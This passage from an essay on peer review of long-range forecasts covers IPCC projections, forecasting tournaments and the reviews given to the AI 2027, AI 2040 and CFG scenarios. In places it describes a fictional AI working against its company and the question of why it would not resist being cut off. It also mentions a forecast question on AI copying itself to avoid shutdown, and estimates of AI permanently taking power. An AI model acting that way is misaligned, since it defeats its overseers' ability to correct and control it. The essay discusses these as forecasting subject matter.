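| Replace the manufacturer's brochure with an independent price survey | 2 days | Yes |
| Cut the share of companies that close, and correct every figure that depends on it | 1 week | Yes |
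| Add a scenario in which the grid survives | 5 weeks | No |
| Rebuild the scenario on prices that stall in 2030 | 10 weeks | No |

Twelve weeks before publication, the team could have rebuilt the scenario, though it would not have had time to add the new one too. With three weeks left, even a team that fully agrees with the reviewer about prices can only postpone publication or add a caveat. Adding a caveat takes ten minutes, so a team can easily respond to criticism of a premise by changing only the wording.

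Small comments take time too. Sixty rewording requests at ten minutes each take ten hours, not counting replies. If the team works through the comments in page order, it may spend its first days on wording and reach a challenge to the price assumption too late to act on it.

Reviewers generally raise large objections as soon as they can. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used a language model to analyse the review correspondence of *Nature Communications* articles. They found that reviewers were most demanding in the first round and focused more on the main claims than on presentation. In Stephen's sample, the average number of comments fell from 28 in the first round to 12 in the second and 8 in the third.

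Even the first round of review comes after the authors have written a full draft, when a premise is already hard to change. A journal can give authors months to respond, but a scenario team has often promised a publication date. Other people may also be relying on the draft, as climate modellers were on the early numerical targets for the IPCC's 2000 scenarios. A team that has put a year in its title, as *AI 2027* did, has one more reason not to delay publication.

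Authors can also drop promised changes after the last check on the text. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) points out that nothing technically stops authors from ignoring reviewers' suggestions once their paper is accepted, and that checking every manuscript by hand is not feasible. But the effort of revising doesn't explain every failure, since removing the date from the IPCC's paragraph on Himalayan glaciers would have taken minutes.

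### Perhaps the criticisms were wrong

Authors may leave a criticism alone because they think it is mistaken, and sometimes they are right. *A health sciences researcher’s experience of manuscript review comments, 2020–2022*, which covers 65 submissions, describes reviewers asking for details that were already in the manuscript. Reviewers also contradict one another, as Starbuck (2016) notes, so authors cannot follow all of them. Oliver (2016) argues in *The Revolt of the Reviewers* that trying to satisfy incompatible demands produces distorted papers. Accepting a comment therefore does not always improve a paper. In Stephen's study, 13 of the 69 suggestions about literature were requests to cite the reviewer's own work, and authors agreed to seven.

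Giving advice a low weight can also be reasonable. The usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates cancels some of the error in each. If one person is more accurate, the best weight on the advice is the square of the author's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both errors. An author who is typically wrong by 8 years, with a reviewer who is typically wrong by 12, should use a weight of 64 ÷ (64 + 144), or about 0.3. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* adds that people bring habits to the laboratory from the outside world, where trusting others too much can be very harmful.

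Most authors don't know their own typical error, let alone the reviewer's. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, removed this difficulty. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, said how confident they were, saw the answer and confidence of an artificial adviser, and then decided again. The seven advisers differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. For each trial, the researchers calculated the best final answer a person could give with the information available.

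Participants listened more to better advisers, but in this task, at least, some of their resistance to advice was a mistake. They gave too much weight to their own judgement, which made them substantially less accurate than they could have been, even when they had been told how good they and the adviser were. They lost the most accuracy with the best advisers.

Nobody can calculate the best answer for a scenario about 2045, so readers need other evidence to judge whether its authors were right to reject a comment. A written reason isn't enough, because giving a reason usually takes less work than doing a new analysis. When authors in Stephen's study did not act on a comment about a new analysis, a new topic or a method problem, they gave a reason more than 86 per cent of the time. Some of these reasons were surely correct, and others may have been good excuses.

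One test would be to have independent judges rate each comment's merit and estimate the work needed to address it, without knowing what the authors did. Suppose the judges consider 80 comments sound and estimate that half would take little work and half a lot of work. If the authors acted on 36 of the easier ones and 12 of the harder ones, merit alone could not explain the difference. The test would need several judges per comment, since a single reader's verdict on an intelligence paper proved unreliable.

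A randomised test would give stronger evidence. Organisers could collect all the comments on a draft, give the authors a random half at once, and hold back the rest until shortly before publication. Wrong comments would be equally common in both halves, so a lower rate of change in the late half would show how many criticisms fail because of timing. For comments that can soon be checked, such as those on current battery prices, organisers could also count how often the authors rejected a critic who was right.

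## Does review make a long-range forecast more accurate?

Reviewers can improve a document's wording and evidence without making its forecasts more accurate. A direct test would score the forecasts in the draft and the published version against the outcome. Researchers have compared IPCC drafts with approved summaries, but they measured length, wording and purpose, not accuracy. Most scenario documents give no probabilities to score. The nearest evidence comes from climate projections old enough to check, and from tournaments in which forecasters with opposing views tried to persuade one another.

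### Do expert assessments err towards caution?

Review would do harm if it pushed a forecast further in the direction in which it was already wrong. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) found that climate scientists had more often under-predicted than over-predicted the effects of warming, particularly in the IPCC's volumes on physical science, although sceptics often accuse them of alarmism. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggest that it comes from scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation.

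The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. In 2001 IPCC authors thought a substantial rise from this source very unlikely before 2100. Over the next few years satellites showed several of the ice sheet's glaciers speeding up, which the computer models of the time could not reproduce. The IPCC's 2007 volume projected a total rise in sea level of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out any future rapid change in ice flow. Its authors added that faster flow might raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 centimetres, that they could not exclude a larger increase, and that they understood the process too poorly to give an upper bound.

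Whether this was a mistake depends on what the number was for. The IPCC openly declined to put a figure on something it could not model. But someone planning a sea wall needs a figure, and leaving out the least understood process amounts to assuming that the ice keeps flowing at its recent rate. A reader who missed the caveat would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. In 2013, with better models, the IPCC projected 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 for its highest scenario. That supports the critics, although it is also a projection rather than an observation.

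This case is better evidence of how authors work than of what review does. In a separate 2012 study, three of the same four researchers attributed the missing ice-sheet projection partly to new evidence and partly to how the IPCC had chosen and grouped its authors before any reviewer saw a draft. Reviewers could have pushed for more caution or less, since some ask for "may" in place of "will" and others ask authors to spell out the worst case.

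Other evidence points to underestimates, at least for sea level. Roger Pielke, who is better known for criticising exaggerated climate scenarios, found in 2008 that the sea had risen faster than two of three earlier IPCC reports had projected, according to Pieuvre, a science news site in Quebec. Pieuvre also describes a 2009 synthesis of hundreds of studies that identified several subjects on which scientists had underestimated change and none on which they had overestimated it.

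Not everyone agrees that scientists generally underestimate climate change. When a newspaper essay argued that they had done so badly, the climate scientist Alexis Berg replied on Science Feedback, which asks researchers to check media articles, that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The IPCC has also made overestimates. It gave 2035 as a date by which the Himalayan glaciers could disappear, and modellers now consider its highest emissions scenario too high. Brysse and colleagues mention some over-predictions too, though fewer than under-predictions. The tendency to underestimate sea-level rise is fairly well supported, but a reviewer who raised every estimate in a climate report to correct for it would make some of them less accurate.

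### What happens when opponents argue

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument changes long-range forecasts. The 169 participants included experts on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, as well as "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Participants gave probabilities, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and those who succeeded earned money.

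According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Some participants later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. Another wished for calls instead of comment threads.

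*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that forecasters risk less embarrassment when the date is further away, which makes it easier for them to look only for evidence that confirms their views. The paper notes that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

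The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were "concerned" about AI and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of what followed. The question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

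| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

If each group's median is treated as one person's estimate, the concerned group gave the skeptics' estimate a weight of about 0.2, and the skeptics gave the concerned group's almost none. Relative to its starting value, however, each median moved by a fifth. Argument did not cause all of the movement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

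The organisers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, which made them an extreme test. Most reviewers of a scenario hold views closer to its authors'. Scholars who have run joint studies with their intellectual opponents report somewhat more change in beliefs. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said nobody's had, and about 41 per cent called the answer complicated.

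The 2023 participants learned where they disagreed. The skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including mass death and very low well-being, at 30 per cent, and the concerned participants put it at 40. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The participants also looked for a question that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the published account, refers to the "limits" of the method in its subtitle.

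A scenario team could use such a discussion to find the assumption on which its forecast depends, even if nobody's number moves.

### How those forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. For four results, three on standard tests of AI and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely.

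Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. If the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts' forecasts, they would have been more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

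Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy without anyone being persuaded. The median beat a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change or continuing the current trend. A scenario team might therefore get more from asking each reviewer for a number before any discussion than from asking whether they agree with the draft's number. But a median cannot remove an error that everyone shares, and nearly everyone in the tournament expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

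That error has continued. The institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 its members forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert takes. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. One model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

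In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked a wider set of forecasts in October, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, experts had come somewhat closer, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment. *AI 2027* at first overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress was running at about 75 per cent of the predicted pace by July 2026.

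Events have changed people's forecasts more than argument did, though not by much. LEAP members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again nine months later, on a scale where 8 means the technology of a century and 9 means the technology of a millennium. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

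Being scored may help some forecasters. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test results between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated: their stated probabilities matched more closely how often things happened. The superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The experiment had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether seeing their scores helped the researchers improve.

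### Assigned critics and genuine ones

Experiments on group decisions suggest that the critic's sincerity matters. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues had small groups of business students solve a company case. Groups in which some members had to attack a proposal as devil's advocates made better recommendations than groups that looked for consensus, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of such experiments also found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

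Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared three versions of the devil's advocate with a group member who really disagreed. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three versions. One plausible reason is that listeners do not feel they have to persuade a critic who is playing a part, or reconsider their own views.

A scenario team should therefore prefer a reviewer who believes the draft is wrong to a colleague who has agreed to argue against it. But these experiments measured the quality of solutions, not the accuracy of forecasts, and a reviewer who sincerely disagrees can still be mistaken. Team B's members believed their case, and most of their specific claims about Soviet weapons turned out to be wrong.

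### How a group could measure the effect

A team can test whether review made its forecast more accurate by writing down probabilities before reading the comments and again after revising. Once the outcomes are known, it scores both sets with the **Brier score**, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

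The claims have to resolve soon, and Sarma and colleagues recommend questions about AI that resolve within six to 24 months. The claims also need exact wording, as one LEAP question shows. LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. They gave 10 per cent by 2027 and 20 per cent by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that AI had found to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, but formal validation could take several years, according to Todd. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication, so the 2027 forecasts will be scored as if AI had failed. Dan Mayland read those rules and gave 2 per cent for 2027. He will get an excellent score, which he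 more or less predicted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Measuring the effect of review also requires asking for forecasts in the same format before and after. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds instead of percentages, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. A team that switched formats between rounds could mistake the effect of the switch for the reviewers' influence.

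Suppose that the authors of the battery scenario attach five claims about the two years after publication. The outcomes here are invented:

| Claim | Before review | After review | Happened? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery prices fall by at least 8% a year | 80% | 60% | No | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Sales of home batteries rise by a fifth | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
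| A large power company loses household customers | 30% | 20% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| A government charges households for leaving the grid | 40% | 50% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| A planned battery factory opens on time | 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.244** | **0.170** |

Review seems to have improved the average score by 0.074, which would be impressive. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a gap in score of only about 0.05 between the combined forecasts of superforecasters (0.146) and those of regular forecasters (0.195).

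The result depends almost entirely on the first claim, though. If prices had fallen by 8 per cent a year and nothing else had changed, the averages would have been 0.124 before review and 0.130 after it, and the same advice would seem to have made the forecast slightly less accurate.

The team would need to score many more claims to tell whether review improved accuracy. Suppose a claim's true chance is 60 per cent and review moves the forecast from 70 per cent to exactly 60. If the event happens, the revised forecast's Brier score is 0.07 worse than the original's, and if it does not, 0.13 better. The average gain is 0.6 × (−0.07) + 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.01, but the gain varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of about 0.1. For the average gain to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, the team would need about 380 independent claims. If review corrected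 an error of 20 points instead of 10, the team would still need about 96.

Claims from one scenario are also not independent. Falling battery prices would raise sales and encourage households to leave the grid, so the first three claims partly measure the same thing. Several groups could pool their results to get more claims on different subjects, if they all used the same procedure.

Even a large sample would not separate the effect of review from the effect of news, such as the release of GPT-4 during the 2023 project. To separate them, a few authors could update their probabilities on the same day as the others but without seeing the comments, and the team could compare how much each group improved.

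Even if a test showed that review improves accuracy, the result would apply only to near-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so it gave little help in deciding whose forecast for 2100 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare accuracy again when more questions resolve in 2030 and 2050.

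## What review have AI scenarios had, and what did it change?

Participants in the persuasion tournament gave probabilities before and after they argued, so researchers could measure how little those probabilities changed. Groups that write AI scenarios rarely leave a comparable record. They thank their readers by name but keep the drafts and comments private. *AI 2027* went through a great deal of review, but outsiders can trace almost none of its effects.

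*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. During 2027 its AI takes over the company's programming, then its research, and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing China, and in the other it slows down.

### How the team sought review

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, from mid-2025 to an ending, then scrapped the whole draft and started again. *AI 2027* reports about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI policy and dozens on the technology. The group's *About Us* page gives looser figures of hundreds of reviewers and, in different places, "more than a dozen" and over 30 exercises. The team kept running exercises after publication, which may explain the difference.

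Readers commented on shared online documents through dozens of versions. The group thanks 79 of them by name, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who worries about its risks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about its progress. The group therefore did not consult only people who agreed with it. Two of the 79 had also worked on the project. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote its forecast of when very capable AI would arrive, and Tolga Bilge supplied forecasts.

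A tabletop exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players have included researchers at AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The group says the game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this point because it was the last moment in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Players can show that the authors have misjudged how a government would react, but not that the programming AI will arrive years later, because the game starts with it already built.

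### What can be traced

Three large changes to *AI 2027* are public. The authors discarded their first version, added the hopeful ending after finishing the grim one, and let the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite their text in a livelier style. They credit none of these changes to a reviewer, and say they added the second ending to show how things could go better. David Abecassis, who gave early feedback, wrote an alternative branch of the story, which the group links to from its website. Like a red cell's paper, his branch could differ from the main text without changing it.

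The authors' own research left a clearer trail. After publication, critics asked whether the story had come from the research supplements on the website or the other way round. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland then tried to reconstruct what had happened:

| Research topic | Effect on the story, as Kokotajlo recalled it |
|---|---|
| When very capable AI arrives | A crude early version helped to set the date at 2027; later versions did not move it |
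| How fast progress then accelerates | Supplied the milestones, and may have changed the pace |
| Computing power | Went directly into the story |
| What the AIs want | Led the team to give them goals, such as gaining power, that serve almost any purpose |
| Security | Confirmed that China could probably steal the AI |

The two could not remember whether their own early model of the acceleration had changed the story significantly, so they are unlikely to remember what effect one reader's remark had on the fifteenth draft.

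One refusal to change a scenario became public because a reader raised the objection again after publication. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company catches its most advanced AI, Agent-4, working against it and cuts the AI off. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why such a capable system would not see this coming and resist. Kokotajlo answered that he had thought of this objection while writing and had left the story unchanged, partly because an AI might be brilliant at research and poor at company politics. The AI Futures Project reprinted the exchange in its spring 2025 post on reactions and criticism.

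### Why the story kept its date

When the team chose 2027, it was Kokotajlo's median year for human-level AI. Before publication, new modelling and evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided against it because rewriting would take a lot of time and barely change the implications. Kokotajlo has said they would have rewritten it if the modelling had made 2027 look implausible.

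They defended the date by pointing out that 2027 was still the single most likely year, or mode. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 24% | 36% |
| 2028 | 18% | 54% |
| 2029 | 12% | 66% |
| 2030 or later, spread over many years | 34% | 100% |

The forecaster thinks AI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but the median forecast is 2028, with a 64 per cent chance that AI arrives after 2027. The difference matters to readers deciding how soon to prepare.

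A scenario that includes only likely events will also tend to show AI developing too quickly. Replying to a reader who had written a slower scenario, the AI Futures Project supposed that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each had a 30 per cent chance of happening. Such a scenario would leave out all three because each is unlikely. But any of them could delay AI, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

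The authors disclosed Kokotajlo's later median in the website's first footnote. On the scale of depth used for the battery scenario, this was a change in wording made in response to a doubt about the premise. Their own account supports the idea that the amount of work a change requires decides such cases. Their other reason, that a government unprepared for 2027 is probably unprepared for 2028, is also reasonable. But the year was in the title, and many readers took it as the authors' expectation. Lifland later said that the scenario was faster than about 80 per cent of the futures he considered possible, and that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer or taken the time to move the story back. In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

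### The model that few reviewers read

The most detailed criticism after publication concerned the supplement that forecast when AI would become a superhuman programmer, which few people had reviewed. The team sent it to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but Lifland believes that almost none of them looked at it. The team also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for help, but mainly to estimate the model's inputs, not to judge its design. FutureSearch then became a co-author. Lifland estimates that the team spent roughly 5 per cent as much effort on this model as on the scenario.

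One version of the model extended a trend in the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It gave weight to the possibility that each doubling of this length comes faster than the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes five months, that each later one takes 10 per cent less time, and that the target is a task of 128 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty:

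| Task length AI can handle today | Doublings needed | Months, if every doubling takes five months | Months, if doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 35 | 26 |
| About 1 minute | 13 | 65 | 37 |
| About 1 second | 19 | 95 | 43 |

Peter Johnson, an early critic, joked that the model would produce human-level AI within a few years from "a sloth with an abacus". The starting point hardly matters, mainly because the model assumes that the trend accelerates. With a steady trend, an AI that can handle only one-second tasks needs five more years than one that can handle hour-long tasks. With the accelerating trend, it needs 17 more months, and no starting point, however low, takes more than 50 months.

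The AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented the accelerating trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made clear how strongly the trend affected the results. But it denied that the trend applied to systems as weak as sloths, saying that neither the data nor the arguments for acceleration cover them. It also said that a separate method, which estimated the gaps between doing well on tests and doing real programming work, was less affected by the problem and had influenced the authors more.

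The fullest critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Published on 19 June, it worked through the model's assumptions and code, which ran to only about 300 lines. Lifland read the article for errors before it appeared, and titotal called the AI 2027 authors open to criticism and generally helpful. On 8 June, after titotal had written most of the article, Lifland released an updated model, which titotal judged had met some of the objections but left most standing.

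Other readers thought titotal went too far. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match to past data. He also complained about the word "bad" in the title. Mowshowitz was one of the 79 named reviewers of *AI 2027*, so he was not an outsider to the project.

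How much the faults matter depends on what the model was for. If it was only a check that 2027 was not absurd, a crude model would be enough. Kokotajlo describes its role as somewhere between a check on the story and a source for it. But Lifland has also said that the team published it to justify the dates, and the website describes the scenario as a "research-backed" forecast. A reader could easily have assumed that the dates came from the model.

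Because of a drawing error, the curve on the published graph of task lengths did not match the model. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions in February 2026, AI progress on this measure was running at 66 per cent of the pace of the published curve but 104 per cent of the pace of a central run of the model. The forecast was therefore either far too fast or nearly exact, depending on which line a grader used. A reviewer could have found the error by comparing the graph with the code, without knowing anything about the future.

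Reviewers who are asked to comment on a story mostly comment on the story rather than the rest of the document. IPCC reviewers wrote far fewer comments on the later pages of a chapter. In both cases, a long list of reviewers did not guarantee that anyone had examined a given part.

### How the dispute stands in late 2026

Several critics attacked the pace of the story after the superhuman programmer arrives. Steve Newman, one of the 79 reviewers, pointed out that the authors thought superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it. That requires a speed-up of around 250 times in every part of research. A single slow step would prevent it, and Newman expected at least one. The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and another of the 79, who argued that an AI better than the best researchers would by definition handle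 every step they can. Greenblatt acknowledged that limited computing power could be an obstacle. It is not publicly known whether Newman raised the objection on a draft.

Other critics bet money on their doubts. Diego Basch and the group each staked $100 on whether AI will reach the superhuman-programmer milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, staked $800 against $100 that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate by April 2028 than a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. At those odds, Kulveit profits on average only with a better than 89 per cent chance of being right. Both bets are open.

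The first full grading supported the critics who thought the scenario too fast. On quantitative measures, progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 per cent. The best score on a test of programming reached 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, against a predicted 85 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

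Their expectations have since moved a long way:

| Date | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI most likely in 2027, with Kokotajlo's median in 2028 |
| Early 2026 | An AI that could replace a company's programmers by late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same milestone by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | An AI that could replace a company's researchers, a harder milestone, probably during 2027 |

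*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change to new measurements of task length and the impressive performance of a new Claude model. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added other ways to forecast automated programming, because nobody knew what task length would count as full automation. This was a basic weakness in the method that critics had been arguing over.

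The November change came mainly from one outside measurement. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. They reckoned this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up by November a chance of under 4 per cent.

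METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The same conversion then gives between 1.2 and 2.4 times, which could mean anything from modest help to a dramatic change. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. The urgency may justify the haste, but they published a much larger claim than the original date without the months of review that the scenario had.

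None of this settles the argument. A speed-up of 1.7 times is far below 250, so Newman's bottleneck could still appear. titotal criticised how the authors reached their date, and an early arrival would not make that reasoning sound. The authors' model did not predict the November estimate, and they could not say with confidence why. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50. In January 2026 the authors' own medians supported the criticism that 2027 was too early. By November they no longer did, although the predicted systems had not arrived at either date.

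### *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026, after about a year of work. *AI 2040* presents its recommended course, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and hold back superintelligence until 2040. The introduction mentions conversations with experts at leading AI companies, tabletop exercises and discussions with policymakers, but does not give the number of any of these. Greenblatt, who had reviewed *AI 2027*, was now a co-author.

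Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by Scott Alexander, describes some edits. Colleagues removed Alexander's phrase "Golden Path" for the chosen speed of AI development. The team also moved a section on dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because they feared that Washington policymakers would find it weird. These edits changed wording and structure, and the team made them by imagining how readers would react. Similarly, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement, a team member explained that the scenario covers enhancing human intelligence only briefly, partly because the subject would "raise a lot of hackles". IPCC authors also censor themselves when writing summaries, to avoid crossing a government's red line.

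The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* still contained an error after a year of work. A reader commenting on the announcement noticed a footnote in which the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude", where the authors evidently meant 200-fold. In a separate comment, a reader pointed out that the scenario leaves out the possibility that the American government would take over the AI companies.

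Larsen's (2026) list of further research in *Plan A*, dated the day after publication, already cites two published critiques that raise deeper objections. Tom Davidson, an economist of AI, warned that the plan would leave "dry tinder", a huge stock of computing power that countries could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and another reviewer of *AI 2027*, leaned towards regulating AI at home first. Larsen's response was open and required little of the team. He left the plan unchanged, suggested that people write alternative scenarios, including one that limits computing power, and acknowledged that the team itself had disagreed about how well countries could hide secret AI projects.

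### A scenario set with a written account of its feedback

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, recorded more about what its reviewers changed. It worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and consulted 20 experts, excluding people employed by AI companies. It sent them a draft in September, held feedback sessions in November, and took written comments and calls from January to April. Besides holding open discussions, it asked specialists specific questions, such as how AI might help someone develop a biological weapon, which it put to biosecurity experts.

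The scenarios began as the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up its own development threefold. The team removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into ten narratives.

CFG says feedback from reviewers led it to alter one of those narratives substantially. The draft assumed that an AI race between states would lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long, divided standoff. CFG kept the conflict and added the standoff as a second ending, which changed the narrative's structure and loosened its original assumption. The team also expanded its coverage of how AI would affect major economies.

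After Chinese companies released strong models that anyone could download, CFG made a late change to an ending of another scenario, spreading AI development across more countries. CFG admits that it made such late updates without structured outside feedback.

Even this careful process left an error in the published method. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than one year, but later defines it as at least one year when explaining which combinations it excluded. CFG also decided not to say how likely any scenario was, yet one of the report's main conclusions is that non-disruptive scenarios are "unlikely". A reviewer assigned to compare the method with the conclusions might have caught both problems.

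CFG's record still falls short of a comment log, because the team grouped the comments privately and published none of them, whether accepted or rejected. Its reviewers also overlap with the people whose work they might have been checking. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson all commented on CFG's scenarios, and CFG drew on *AI 2027* for its estimates of computing power. The same mistake could therefore go unnoticed in both projects.

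### Publishing the reviews themselves

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, went further in 2021 and published reviewers' comments in full. Joe Carlsmith, who worked there, released a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April of that year. It estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith broke the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

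0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

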